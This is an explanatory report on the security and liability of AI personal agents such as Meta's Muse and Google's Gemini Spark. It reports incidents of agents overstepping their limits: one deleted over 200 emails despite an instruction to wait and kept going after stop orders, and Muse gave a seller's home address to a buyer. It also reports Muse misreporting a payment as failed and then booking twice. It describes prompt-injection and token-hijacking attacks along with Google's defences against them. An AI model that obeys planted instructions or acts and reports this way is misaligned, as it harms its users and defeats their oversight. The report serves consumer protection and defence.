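The 6,800 figure is a count of host names, so we can't tell from it how many people had something sensitive exposed. Suppose Claroc opened 300 pages and these six were the only sensitive ones. At that rate, there would be 136 sensitive pages across all 6,800 host names. That estimate would be too high if the researchers chose pages with interesting titles, and too low if they found more sensitive pages than they described.

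The archive may also have missed some shared pages. DomainTools, which runs a passive DNS network, says it records what its sensors are "able to see", which isn't every lookup on the internet. A page that nobody had opened wouldn't have appeared.

Users had chosen to share these pages. Claroc didn't contact them, so it couldn't confirm who the pages were meant for. Some users may have been happy for anyone to read theirs, though that seems unlikely for a loan application or notes on a confidential call. The employees in the holiday calendar probably had no say in whether a colleague gave their names to Muse or published them.

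Claroc found no evidence that anyone had misused the pages, but it couldn't tell whether somebody else had found them first. Searching a DNS archive leaves no trace on Meta's computers, although opening the pages would.

### Meta's response

Claroc reported the problem through Meta's bug bounty on 8 October and published its findings on 18 October. Meta paused sharing on 20 October, after journalists asked about it. Links therefore still worked 12 days after the private report, and the method was public for the last two of those days. According to Cornelißen, none of 40 previously open pages loaded when checked on 20 October.

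Meta has since restored sharing. Europa Press' *Meta reactiva la función de compartir contenido de Muse* (2026) reported on 23 October that Singleton, the Meta vice president, had announced a fix. Pages shared before the fix have new addresses, and anyone who opens an old link is told to ask the owner for the new one. Singleton accepted that this was a nuisance but said protecting users' data had to come first.

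Changing the addresses makes the archived links useless, but the old titles remain in the archives. A title such as "loan application" followed by a bakery's name reveals something even if the page is gone. Anyone who copied a page before 20 October still has the copy. Singleton's announcement, as Europa Press quotes it, doesn't explain how Meta builds the new addresses, and a replacement link calls for the same caution as any other public page.

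Meta and Claroc disagree about what was exposed. Claroc wrote about shared conversations, while Meta says the problem affected only "artifacts", apparently meaning pages and documents that Muse had made, not shared chats. Most of the six examples could be artifacts. If Meta is right, people who shared only a chat weren't affected, but the loan application was still exposed.

Fortune (2025) had already reported that shared conversations with Grok, ChatGPT and Meta's AI app had appeared in Google's search results, and that many Meta users hadn't realised they were publishing theirs. Shared Claude chats appeared in Google in July 2026 through links that somebody had posted publicly, but a Muse user's link could be recorded even if the user never posted it anywhere.

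An older flaw in Meta's chatbot had a similar cause. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the researcher Sandeep Hodkasia received other people's prompts and answers by changing the message identifier in his own request. Muse's identifiers were hard to guess, unlike the chatbot's, but in both cases Meta's servers sent the content to someone with the right identifier without checking whether that person was allowed to see it.

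### Wardle's attack on the Mac app

Meta released a Mac app for Muse on 17 September 2026. With the user's permission, the app can read local files, Messages, Notes and Calendar. It keeps running after the user closes its window. Four days after the release, Wardle published a zero-day in the app, a flaw that Meta hadn't yet fixed. Wardle founded the Objective-See Foundation, a Mac security organisation, and used to work for NASA and the US National Security Agency.

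The flaw was in Muse's dictation feature. When a user speaks to Muse, the app sends the recording to a server that turns it into text. An undocumented setting controlled which server the app used, and any program running under the user's account could change it. Columbus reports that such a program needed no special macOS permissions.

Suppose malicious software is already running on Anna's Mac.

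1. It changes the setting so that the app sends dictation to the attacker's server.
2. The app contacts that server and includes the access token that controls Anna's agent, as it would with Meta's own server.
3. The attacker copies the token and uses it to give Muse orders as if they came from Anna.

The attacker could also receive whatever Anna dictated. Tech Times UK's *'I'd Never Use Muse'* (2026) adds that the flaw could let an attacker insert their own prompts. Arntz's *Meta’s Muse AI assistant has a zero-day* (2026), written for the security company Malwarebytes, says that one simple command in the Mac's terminal was enough to hijack Muse.

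Wardle showed that the attack could reach beyond the Mac. From a compromised Muse session, he obtained the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona and made the phone start scanning for nearby Bluetooth devices. The stolen token let him use Muse's existing connection to the phone, so he didn't need to put malicious software on it.

Meta fixed the app within a day by removing the setting from the public version, and Wardle confirmed the fix on 22 September. This closed the route to the token, but would not by itself have cancelled a token that someone had already copied.

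### How serious was the Mac flaw?

Singleton called the flaw a local privilege escalation and stressed that it was not a remote exploit. In a local privilege escalation, an attacker who can already run programs on a computer gains powers those programs shouldn't have. A remote exploit lets an attacker in from outside. Wardle's attack didn't provide that initial access, so a user would not have lost control of Muse just by visiting a web page or receiving an email.

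Wardle replied that an attacker could trick the user into providing it. In a scam called ClickFix, a web page shows a fake error message or security check, with instructions to paste a command into the computer to fix the problem. The visitor unknowingly runs the attacker's program, and the attacker can be anywhere in the world.

Both descriptions are accurate, so the severity depends on what the attacker gains from the second stage. Malicious software on a Mac can do a lot of damage without Muse, including reading many of the user's files. But macOS normally makes a program ask permission before using data such as the user's location or calendar. Anna may have given Muse that access but refused it to a strange program. *Meta Muse Flaw Exposed Mac Users* (Gonzales, 2026) describes the danger as malicious software abusing the permissions that users had already given the agent.

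The token could also give the attacker access to accounts that Anna had never opened on that Mac, because Muse connects to them from the cloud. Cleaning the computer wouldn't end that access if the token still worked. The attack can fairly be called "local" because it started on her Mac, but the term understates how far it could spread.

Wardle left the protections on Meta's cloud machine intact. Muse could carry out orders that appeared to come from Anna even while her mail password stayed in the credential store and Sentinel worked correctly. Approval prompts might have stopped some of these orders if the attacker couldn't use the same token to approve them.

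### Why ordinary mistakes matter more with an agent

In one case, Meta put a secret where other computers routinely record it. In the other, it released an app with a hidden setting that other programs could change. Programmers made mistakes like these long before language models existed, and neither case needed an unusual attack on AI.

The potential damage was greater because Muse's token controlled an agent that could read a mailbox, send messages and use a phone. Someone with a stolen token might also have been able to export the agent's files, as James did with his own. By comparison, the same hidden setting in an ordinary dictation app might give an attacker recordings and access to a dictation account.

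Sharing carries a similar risk, because an agent can gather facts from several accounts into one page. Muse had already put the addresses, mortgages and income together in the property investor's report, so a stranger who found it didn't have to search through emails and bank records for them.

Each new app or feature also gives attackers another place to look for weaknesses, even if Meta secures the cloud machine better. The safest design limits what any one token or link can do. A dictation service needs permission to receive a recording, but it doesn't need a token that controls the whole agent. If the Mac app had sent a token that worked only for dictation, Wardle could still have redirected Anna's voice, but he would not have gained control of her Muse.

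## How do Google, OpenAI and Anthropic protect their agents' users?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all make their agents ask the user before certain actions and run at least some of the agents' work on a virtual machine. Google has published far more about its defences than the other two. But it describes many of them only for Chrome or for business customers, so it isn't clear whether everyone who uses Gemini Spark gets them.

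Google has renamed Spark since its launch. In October 2026, it moved Spark into the main Gemini app behind a button marked "Task" (Li, 2026, *Gemini 'Task' redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*). By 18 November, Spark was called "Tasks" and was free in the US (Europa Press, 2026, *El agente Gemini Spark de Google ahora se llama 'Tasks'*). Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that five other countries also got free access. Google wrote most of its safety advice while the product was still called Spark.

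### Where Spark runs and what it can reach

Spark does much of its work in Google's cloud, where it has a browser and a computer for running code. It can also browse through Chrome on the user's computer, or work with files on a Mac. On the Mac, it can open only the files the user has permitted, according to Google's *Gemini Spark updates*. Users can give the Mac jobs from another device, so someone with the user's unlocked phone might be able to reach those files too.

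A Spark task can move from the user's Chrome to a cloud browser while it is running. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, if Anna closes her laptop while Spark is using her Chrome, Spark may finish the job in the cloud browser. If she presses "Stop" in Chrome's side panel, the browsing there ends, but Gemini may carry on in the cloud browser or with another tool. To cancel the whole task, she has to press the "Stop" button in Spark's text box.

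Besides Gmail, Calendar and Drive, Spark can use Docs, Keep, Photos, YouTube and the user's contacts, including those saved on devices where the user is signed in. It also works with several apps from other companies.

It's hard to tell which of these apps are on by default. Google's Australian announcement said that users choose whether to turn Spark on and which apps it connects to. But Google's help page on connected apps says that some "are designed to automatically work with Gemini", without naming them. And if a user types @ and the name of an unconnected app in a request, Gemini either connects it or asks for permission first. So Anna could have more apps connected than she remembers choosing.

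Spark can receive text from strangers in several ways. It can watch email, blogs, news sites and social media, and start working when something changes. According to Google's product page, users can also start a task by forwarding an email to Gemini. Gemini then has to distinguish what the user wants from what the email's author wrote, and prompt injection exploits the difficulty of doing so.

### What needs approval, and whether Spark can buy things

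Google says it designed Spark to ask before "certain actions", and gives examples.

| Action | What Google says Spark does |
|---|---|
| Send a message | Asks first |
| Buy something | Asks first, and may have the user enter the payment details |
| Submit a web form | Asks first |
| Sign in to a website with a Google account | Asks first |
| Start a task that involves browsing | Asks first, and shows its plan |
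| Edit a document that other people share | Has the user review the planned edits |
| Change many private items in Google's to-do list app | Can go ahead without asking |

Google also lists "modifying your data" among the actions that need confirmation, but the to-do list is an exception, and there may be others. For example, the sample prompt for the trip spreadsheet has Spark add new bookings "automatically". Google may treat the user's original instruction as approval for every later edit, or it may not consider edits to a private spreadsheet risky. Which explanation is right matters if an attacker sends a fake booking.

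Before Spark starts a browsing task, Anna approves a plan it made without having read the websites. Her approval can't take account of anything hidden on them, so Spark has to catch that later.

Spark can buy things, and US users can now pay by card through Visa and Mastercard tokens, according to Rijo. A payment token replaces the card number, and the card network can restrict where it works, so a stolen token is less useful than a stolen card number. However, a hijacked agent could still use the token to buy the wrong thing. Gemini's web app also lets people buy from some shops with Google Pay, according to Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps*, but this is a feature of Gemini in general.

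US users in all but five states can also ask the AI to call businesses for them. Private information could leak during these calls, and a filter on web traffic wouldn't catch it.

### How Chrome checks an agent's actions

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) is Google's most detailed account of its defences. Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, wrote the post in December 2025, five months before Google announced Spark. Chrome treats the model that reads web pages as vulnerable to prompt injection, so other components can overrule it.

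Suppose Anna asks Gemini to book a room on a hotel's website. A guest review there contains a hidden instruction to open her webmail and copy her latest message into a comment box.

1. The planning model reads the page, including the review. Google has trained this model on known attacks and uses spotlighting to make it favour Anna's instructions over the page's text. It might still obey the review and propose opening her webmail.
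2. Chrome checks whether the webmail site is relevant to booking a hotel room. If it isn't, the agent can't go there.
3. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with Anna's goal. It can veto the action.
4. After a veto, the critic tells the planning model what was wrong so that it can try again. If it keeps failing, it can hand the task back to Anna.
5. Meanwhile, a classifier checks each page for prompt injection and can block actions that result from it.
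6. Before a payment, a message or another important step, the agent tries to stop and ask Anna to approve it or do it herself.

The critic receives only a short description of the proposed action, not the review itself, so an attacker can't use the page to influence it directly. This is a version of the two-model design described earlier, and Google says it was partly inspired by CaMeL, a research project at its AI laboratory.

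The critic can still approve a harmful action that looks like part of the task. For example, if the hotel's own site is fraudulent and asks for Anna's passport number, entering it in a booking form seems to serve her goal. The critic also has less information about the situation than the planning model. Parker presents this as a reasonable trade-off because the critic only has to approve or reject actions.

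### Limits on which sites an agent can use

The check in the second step relies on what Google calls Agent Origin Sets. An origin is roughly what a browser treats as one website. For each task, Chrome keeps one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. If Anna wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the agent might read the recipe site and fill a basket on the supermarket's site. Information from either site can go only to the supermarket.

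Chrome can also hide parts of a page from the model. An advert often comes from a different site than the page around it, and if that site isn't on either list, the model doesn't receive the advert. When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome lets the agent open it only if it is a known, public address. This should block the trick of hiding a password-reset code in the address of a picture. Ordinary software enforces this rule, so clever wording can't override it.

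Google hadn't built all of this when Parker described it. The first version kept only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) still includes limits on sites among Chrome's main protections for agents, but doesn't say whether Google has added the read-only list.

Site limits are weakest in webmail, where a personal agent does much of its work. When Anna asks for a summary of her webmail, the attacker's email, her private messages and the "Send" button are all on the one site the agent needs. Her remaining protections are the critic, the classifier and the request for her approval before the agent sends anything.

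Google tests these defences with automated attacks on Chrome and measures how often they succeed, but Parker gives no figures. Most published figures for Gemini are for the model alone. SecurityWeek reports a test by Google DeepMind in which a program wrote malicious emails, dropped the ones that failed and kept improving the promising ones. Its success rate was 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Both models are older than Gemini 3.5, which Spark used at launch, so these results are weak evidence of how well Spark resists attacks today. They do show why Google added other layers of defence, since the attack still worked more than half the time against the improved model.

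Google's security team says prompt injection "is not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". The company pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaking the security boundaries around Chrome's agent, much less than Meta offers for Muse.

### Which of these defences protect Spark?

When Google announced Spark in May 2026, Willison looked for an explanation of how it would handle prompt injection. The best he found was a post for business customers, *Everything Google Cloud customers need to know coming out of Google I/O* (Kurian, 2026). Google has published more since, but it still describes its protections in separate documents about different products.

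| Defence | Does Google say it applies to Spark? |
|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Yes |
| Handing the browser to the user for passwords and payment details | Yes |
| Limits on sites and actions | Yes, but only the Chrome post explains how they work |
| The critic | For browsing through Chrome, which Spark can use; unknown for the cloud browser |
| The classifier that checks each page | Described for Chrome's agent; unknown for the cloud browser |
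| A new virtual machine for every task | Only for Spark in Gemini Enterprise, a product for businesses |
| A gateway that checks all traffic for sensitive data | Only for Spark in Gemini Enterprise |
| Keeping credentials away from the agent | For Gemini Enterprise, and for passwords saved in Chrome |

The entry for the critic depends on how Spark is browsing. Berschadski says the critic works with "auto browse", the Chrome feature that lets an agent operate websites. Spark uses auto browse when it works through Chrome on a computer. If Anna then closes her laptop, the task may move to the cloud browser, probably without her noticing a difference. Google hasn't said whether the critic also works there.

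The business version of Spark also appears to keep less data between tasks. Kurian says every task there runs in a temporary virtual machine, so that data never overlaps between sessions. The consumer version keeps its cookies and working files between sessions, which could let an attacker keep access from one session to the next. Google warns on its help page that a planted instruction could make Spark run a harmful command or install compromised software that keeps sending data out. It suggests deleting the saved browser and computer data as protection.

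Google may use some of the business protections in the consumer version without saying so. It has the technology, and the two products share a name. But consumers can't count on protections that Google has promised only to business customers.

### Attacks on Gemini

The best-known attack on Gemini started with a calendar invitation. *Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini's web and phone apps and on Google Assistant, the company's older voice assistant. The attacks arrived through everyday items such as emails, invitations and shared documents.

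In a typical case, the attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in the event's title. When the victim later asks Gemini what is on the calendar, Gemini reads the title along with the other events and may treat it as a command. In some cases, the instructions were to wait until the victim typed an ordinary word such as "thanks" before acting, which made the action look like a response to the victim.

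The researchers used this to delete calendar events, start a video call that showed the victim, and control a boiler and window shutters in a connected home. Other attacks left false information in Gemini's long-term memory. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risk.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google before publishing. After Google added defences, they reassessed the risk as very low to medium. By June 2025, according to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Gemini's protections included training on attacks, classifiers that look for malicious instructions, and safeguards in the software around the model.

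The study is about an older assistant, and its attacks may all fail against Spark. But Spark could make one step easier for an attacker. The victims in the study had to ask Gemini about their calendars, while a Spark user can schedule a daily summary and not have to ask each time.

The second case was a conventional software flaw, CVE-2026-0628. Gal Weizman, a researcher at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a malicious browser extension could take over Chrome's Gemini side panel. The extension could use a common permission that ad blockers also rely on to insert its own code into the Gemini web app as the panel loaded it.

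Google gave the panel more access than the Gemini web app has in an ordinary tab, so that it could help with whatever the user was doing. Code inserted into the panel could therefore turn on the camera and microphone, take screenshots of websites and read local files. The victim had to install the extension first, but people often install extensions, and an update can make a harmless one malicious.

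Google fixed the flaw in January 2026, four months before it announced Spark, so it never affected Spark users who kept Chrome up to date. The flaw resembles Wardle's attack on Muse's Mac app, in which a program with few permissions of its own used the agent's. The critic would not have stopped an attack through this flaw, because the attacker's code ran in the panel and didn't need to influence the planning model.

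There appears to be no public report of a security flaw in Spark itself, but this is weak evidence that it is safe. Only paying subscribers could use Spark for its first months, and Google can fix software on its own servers without telling anyone. Muse, by contrast, was free from the start and came with large rewards for finding flaws in it.

### OpenAI's Dots

OpenAI gives each Dot its own cloud computer and has the user approve purchases. It also lets Dots fill in logins from a password manager, so nobody has to type a password into the chat. This doesn't show whether the model can see the password, or where OpenAI keeps the access tokens for connected accounts.

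OpenAI has explained more about its earlier agents. In December 2025, it described an attack that its automated attacker had found against the agent in its Atlas web browser. The user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While going through the inbox, the agent opened a planted email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained the model to resist this kind of attack.

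The next month, OpenAI described a rule for its agents that was much like Chrome's check on web addresses. An agent could load an address automatically only if a separate index of the public web already contained it. An address with Anna's reset code at the end wouldn't be in the index, because no one would have published it. OpenAI announced this rule months before Dots existed, but it may well use it in Dots too.

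### Anthropic's Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Claude Cowork in January 2026, at first as a preview for Mac users. Unlike the cloud agents, Cowork ran its commands in a virtual machine on the user's own computer and could open only the folders that the user chose. Anthropic said Cowork would ask before taking significant actions, but warned that it could delete files if told to and that prompt injection remained a risk.

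With this design, Anthropic doesn't need to keep a permanent copy of the user's files, although the model still has to receive the text it works on. The user can also see which folders the agent can access. If Anna shares only a folder of receipts, a planted instruction can't make the agent read the tax returns she keeps in another folder.

The virtual machine could contact only approved internet addresses. Two days after the release, PromptArmor showed how to get around this restriction. Its researchers hid instructions in a document that posed as a skill, a file of reusable instructions. When the user asked Cowork to apply the skill, Cowork uploaded the user's files to Anthropic's servers, which were approved. The hidden instructions included a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, so the files went to that account.

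A list of approved addresses couldn't stop this, because it involved the wrong account at a legitimate address. Any agent allowed to contact a large shared service has the same problem. A filter that lets Muse or Spark reach a file-storage site also has to check whose account the file is going to.

### The four agents compared

Outsiders have publicly tested only Meta's design all the way from the first web page to the credential store, and their attack succeeded. The other designs may be stronger or weaker. In the table, "unknown" means that the answer isn't clear from the company's public documents, and the Cowork column describes the January 2026 release.

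| | Muse | Gemini Spark | Dots | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent runs | A virtual machine for each user in Meta's cloud | Google's cloud, plus the user's Chrome or Mac | A cloud computer for each Dot | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Who holds the credentials | Meta, in a store on the user's virtual machine but outside the agent's container | Google, which also saves sign-in cookies in the cloud browser | A password manager for some logins; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
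| What controls outgoing traffic | Sentinel | Limits on sites while browsing; a gateway for businesses; otherwise unknown | Unknown | A list of approved addresses |
| What needs approval | Actions that no existing permission covers | Messages, purchases, web forms, browsing tasks and some changes to data | Every purchase; otherwise unknown | "Significant" actions |
| Is the design published? | Largely | In part, mostly for Chrome and businesses | Very little | In part |

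## What happens when an agent makes a mistake or an unwanted purchase?

The user usually has to fix the mistake, and often pays for it too. Even without an attacker, an agent can do harm by losing an instruction, interpreting a permission too broadly or misreporting what it has done. Approval prompts catch some of these errors, but only if the agent shows them and the user reads them.

### Summer Yue's inbox

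In February 2026, Summer Yue connected OpenClaw to her main email inbox. Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenClaw isn't a Meta product. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted more than 200 emails.

Yue used her phone to order the agent to stop, but it continued until she got to the computer. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her pleading with it. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote on X on 23 February, in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

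Yue thought the inbox was probably too large, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the agent's software replaces earlier text with a shorter version, which is called compaction. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports that compaction removed Yue's safety constraint. The model still had the job of tidying the inbox but not the instruction to wait.

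This fits with how well OpenClaw had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. That inbox probably never filled its context window, so Yue could learn little from it about how OpenClaw would handle her real one. She didn't think this was the whole explanation, though. She had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in OpenClaw's files, and wrote that she might have missed something.

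Reports differ on the damage. Axios wrote that the agent deleted files from Yue's Mac, but the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says only that it reportedly tried to delete her emails. Yue's own post is about her inbox.

Yue's instruction to wait was only text in the conversation, so the safeguard was lost when compaction removed it. If OpenClaw had held a read-only access token, the mail service would have rejected the deletions even after the instruction was lost. Muse's approval prompts come from Sentinel, which runs outside the model, so compaction alone shouldn't remove them. Yue's orders to stop were similarly weak because they were just more messages to an agent that was already busy. The agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but that promise is also only text and can't be relied on unless something in the software changes.

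### A keyboard sale in Toronto

In September 2026, Muse invited a stranger to a user's home. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, had as an experiment let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a computer keyboard.

A buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available. Muse replied from Robb's account, agreed a price and sent Robb's address. Usman came with his wife and daughter and thought throughout that he was talking to Robb, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times from a message Muse later sent Robb. Usman arrived at about 9:15pm. At 9:27 Muse told him "Yep I'm here!", though Robb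 wasn't available and didn't know anyone was coming. Usman left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, but says he never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. Singleton replied that Meta had investigated similar reports and consistently found that "Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb says Muse didn't ask him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Singleton didn't say how many similar reports there had been.

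Muse wrote "I never asked for consent", but this is weak evidence that it exceeded its permissions. Sood (2026) considered that question unclear at the time in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*. The likely answer is in EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), which reports Robb's later account that a standing setting for Marketplace messages let Muse arrange the pickup without his knowledge.

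If so, Muse may have stayed within the permission as its software applied it. The software could class both "still available" and a home address as Marketplace messages, even though only the address brought a stranger to Robb's door. Meta could make Muse ask before it sends an address, which is fairly easy to recognise. It would be harder to catch every sentence that commits the user to something, such as "come round at nine".

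Robb couldn't take his address back either. Google says users can undo an action by following the link in Spark's confirmation and changing the item themselves. This works for a meeting moved to the wrong day, but not for something another person has already read.

### A hotel booked twice

An agent can also be wrong about whether a purchase went through. A journalist for The Information asked Muse to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica, according to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026). Muse told him that the payment had failed and his card hadn't been charged, although it had. After he showed Muse a screenshot of the charge, it gave him a confirmation number, but it had made two bookings. Hotel staff cancelled one, which saved him another $408 plus taxes and fees. Le Fil IA's article is an AI-written summary that no person checked before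 publication, so its details may be unreliable.

This error is familiar in online payments. If a shop takes the money but the confirmation message gets lost, a buyer who tries again pays twice. Link, the payment service that Muse uses, therefore warns against repeated retries and tells users to check the merchant's order history before they approve a second request. Muse's report was wrong, so the journalist couldn't have relied on it for that check.

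We can't tell from these cases how often agents make mistakes, since only the companies know how many sales and bookings went smoothly. Google designed Spark to ask before making purchases, but Android Authority reports that a leaked welcome screen included a warning that the agent could sometimes buy things or share sensitive information without asking.

### Why people approve without reading

Suppose Anna's agent asks for approval 20 times a day, and one request in 500 is a mistake. She will see a mistake about every 25 days. If she checks each request for 15 seconds, catching each mistake will take a little over two hours. That is worth it if the mistake would empty her bank account, but not if it would give a calendar event the wrong colour. Most days she finds nothing wrong, so she learns to press "approve" without checking.

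Web browsers have had the same problem. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied about 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's encryption and 33% of Firefox's, but less than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. So people don't ignore every warning, and the difference between the two browsers suggests that a warning's design affects whether people heed it. Users may approve an agent's prompt even more readily, because they asked for the task and expect to say yes.

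Companies can reduce the number of prompts, but each one they remove is one fewer chance to catch a mistake. If Robb's general permission to answer messages did replace the prompt he wanted, his case shows the downside of letting Muse skip prompts for actions already authorised. Spark prompts users before every browsing task, which gives them more chances to stop it but also more routine questions to answer.

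For payments, Link still asks the user to approve every purchase. It requires a face scan, a fingerprint or a passkey instead of a password, which makes the approval harder to fake. This is good evidence that the account holder was present, but it doesn't show that she read the request, since a face scan can take only a glance at the phone.

### How Muse pays for something

Link is a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Suppose Anna lives in the US, has connected Link to Muse and asks for a large blue raincoat.

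1. Muse finds a coat, adds it to the basket and goes to the checkout.
2. It sends Link a spend request, which states the maximum amount.
3. Anna approves the total in her chat with Muse. If she doesn't answer, the request expires. Link's own FAQ gives the time limit as 30 minutes in one answer and 10 in another.
4. If the shop is one of the more than 1 million businesses that accept Link, Muse pays with Anna's saved payment method. For other shops, as Stripe explains, Link issues a single-use virtual card limited to the approved purchase.
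5. The shop charges the card. It has up to seven days to collect the money, and until then Anna may see a pending charge.

Muse never gets Anna's real card number, and a thief who steals the one-time number from the shop can't use it again. These card protections don't help if Muse mistakenly orders a child's raincoat at the same price. Link states that Anna's approval covers only the amount, and that she is responsible even if the agent buys a different product from the one it showed her.

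Google says its agentic checkout, a US feature for certain shops that accept Google Pay, won't complete a purchase if the price rises above the total the user confirmed. If the wrong item arrives, Google tells the user to contact the merchant.

Link sometimes pays the shop and has Anna reimburse it. When it does, she doesn't get her own card's offers or rewards, according to Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026). This arrangement could also complicate a dispute, because her bank may see a payment to Link that went as planned.

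Anna can separately let an agent read her account balances and past transactions, though it doesn't need them to buy a coat. Disconnecting the agent later doesn't erase what it has already read.

### What Link's protections cover

Meta promoted Muse as the first AI agent with Link's purchase protections. Link's *What’s covered with protections?* gives these limits for eligible purchases.

| Protection | Maximum per claim | Raincoat example |
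|---|---|---|
| Damage, loss and theft | $500 | Somebody steals the coat |
| No-fee returns | $250 | The shop charges Anna to send it back |
| Price protection | $500 | The price drops within 90 days |
| Refund guarantee, for Muse purchases only | $1,000 | The shop probably has to have refused a return |

Link's refund guarantee is the protection most likely to help when Muse buys the wrong thing, but it covers only some purchases made with Link, depending on the shop and the item. *What’s not covered for refund guarantee protection?* excludes tickets, used or customised goods, perishables, jewellery, professional services, anything damaged or defective, shipping charges and taxes. Travel is one of Muse's main uses, but airline tickets aren't covered, and a hotel room probably isn't either because the scheme is for physical goods and digital subscriptions. If somebody else's Muse had bought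 the keyboard Robb was selling, the guarantee would have excluded it as a used item.

Insurance companies fund the protections, and a separate firm, Cover Genius, decides the claims. Stripe can end the scheme at any time and doesn't have to pay if the insurer refuses, according to Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026).

Stripe's help page says the protections apply wherever Muse is available, but its legal terms limit them to US residents. MobileSyrup's *Loblaw is the first Canadian retailer to connect to Muse* (2026) reports that Loblaw, a grocery company, connected in November. Under the legal terms, its Canadian customers have no cover. Even for customers who qualify, the refund guarantee doesn't pay for fresh food.

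Apart from the insurance, Link itself may refund an agent's purchase if the shop won't. Link considers cases such as a double charge, a charge after the user disconnected the agent, or a charge without biometric approval. Users have to apply within 120 days, and Link pays at most $500 per transaction. The journalist's second hotel booking might have qualified as a double charge, or Link might have treated it as a separate purchase because Muse made two real reservations.

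### If the agent buys the wrong item

Anna probably pays for the child's raincoat unless the shop takes it back. Stripe's terms make her responsible for the agent's transactions "as if you had taken the action yourself", including those caused by bugs, hallucinations or misread instructions. She isn't responsible for errors by Stripe. If the agent chose the wrong product, Link won't review a refund request and sends the user to the agent's provider instead.

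Shops have started to take the same position. Target treats purchases by an agent the customer has authorised as "transactions authorized by you", even when the agent makes a mistake, according to EMARKETER's *Target limits liability as AI shopping assistants gain traction*.

In its launch announcement for Muse, Meta refers to Link's protections but doesn't offer any compensation of its own. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that Meta made users of Moltbook, its social network for AI agents, solely responsible for what their agents do. Those terms don't apply to Muse, but they suggest that Meta prefers to hold users responsible for their agents' mistakes.

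US contract law partly supports these terms. Almost every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software to make a binding contract for a person even if nobody reviews it. The Act also lets people undo certain mistakes they make with a company's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct the error. That rule was written in 1999 for errors such as typing "100" instead of "10" into a web form. The Act doesn't clearly cover mistakes made by the buyer's own software.

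US buyers have no general right to return something bought online, so Anna depends on the shop's policy. In the United Kingdom, where OpenAI's Dots became available in December, the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 let consumers cancel most online orders up to 14 days after delivery without giving a reason. This right applies whether the agent or its user chose the wrong coat. It doesn't cover hotel rooms for particular dates, or perishable and custom-made goods.

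### If it buys without approval

Link's help page and terms are harder to reconcile. The help page lists a charge without biometric approval as a possible reason for a refund. The terms, however, say that connecting an agent authorises its transactions "whether those transactions were intended by you or not", and that these transactions don't count as unauthorised under Link's own protection for US consumers.

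US law gives bank customers rights that they can't sign away, so a contract alone can't settle the question. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits a customer's loss when someone else takes money from their bank account without authority, for example with a debit card. The Truth in Lending Act limits the loss from unauthorized use of a credit card to $50.

Both depend on authority, and the 1978 law has a large exception. If a customer gives someone her debit card and that person spends more than she allowed, she is liable until she tells her bank to stop accepting that person's transactions. A bank could argue that Anna gave Muse her card when she connected it. She could reply that Link issues a new card for each approved purchase, so she never gave Muse a card for the purchase she didn't approve.

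It's also unclear who made the payment. The rules under the 1978 law define a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and Muse is neither. A court would have to treat the purchase as an act by Anna, by Meta or perhaps by Stripe, and her rights could depend on which it chose. Stripe's terms require individual arbitration for disputes with US users and rule out class actions. Arbitrators' decisions don't bind courts, so the question may take a long time to settle.

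Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank usually has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next working day, and the customer loses at most £35 unless they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent. But people can consent to a series of payments in advance. It is unclear under the regulations whether an instruction like "buy whatever I need for the trip" counts as consent, and a bank might also call it negligent to give an agent that much freedom.

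### If a fraudster tricks the agent

Suppose the raincoat shop is fake, Anna approves the payment because the price looks right, and the coat never arrives. She authorised the payment, so the US rules on unauthorised payments probably don't help. If she paid by credit card, she can still dispute the charge for non-delivery. She generally has 60 days from the statement to do this in writing. Link may also consider refunding a charge she believes is fraudulent, up to its $500 limit.

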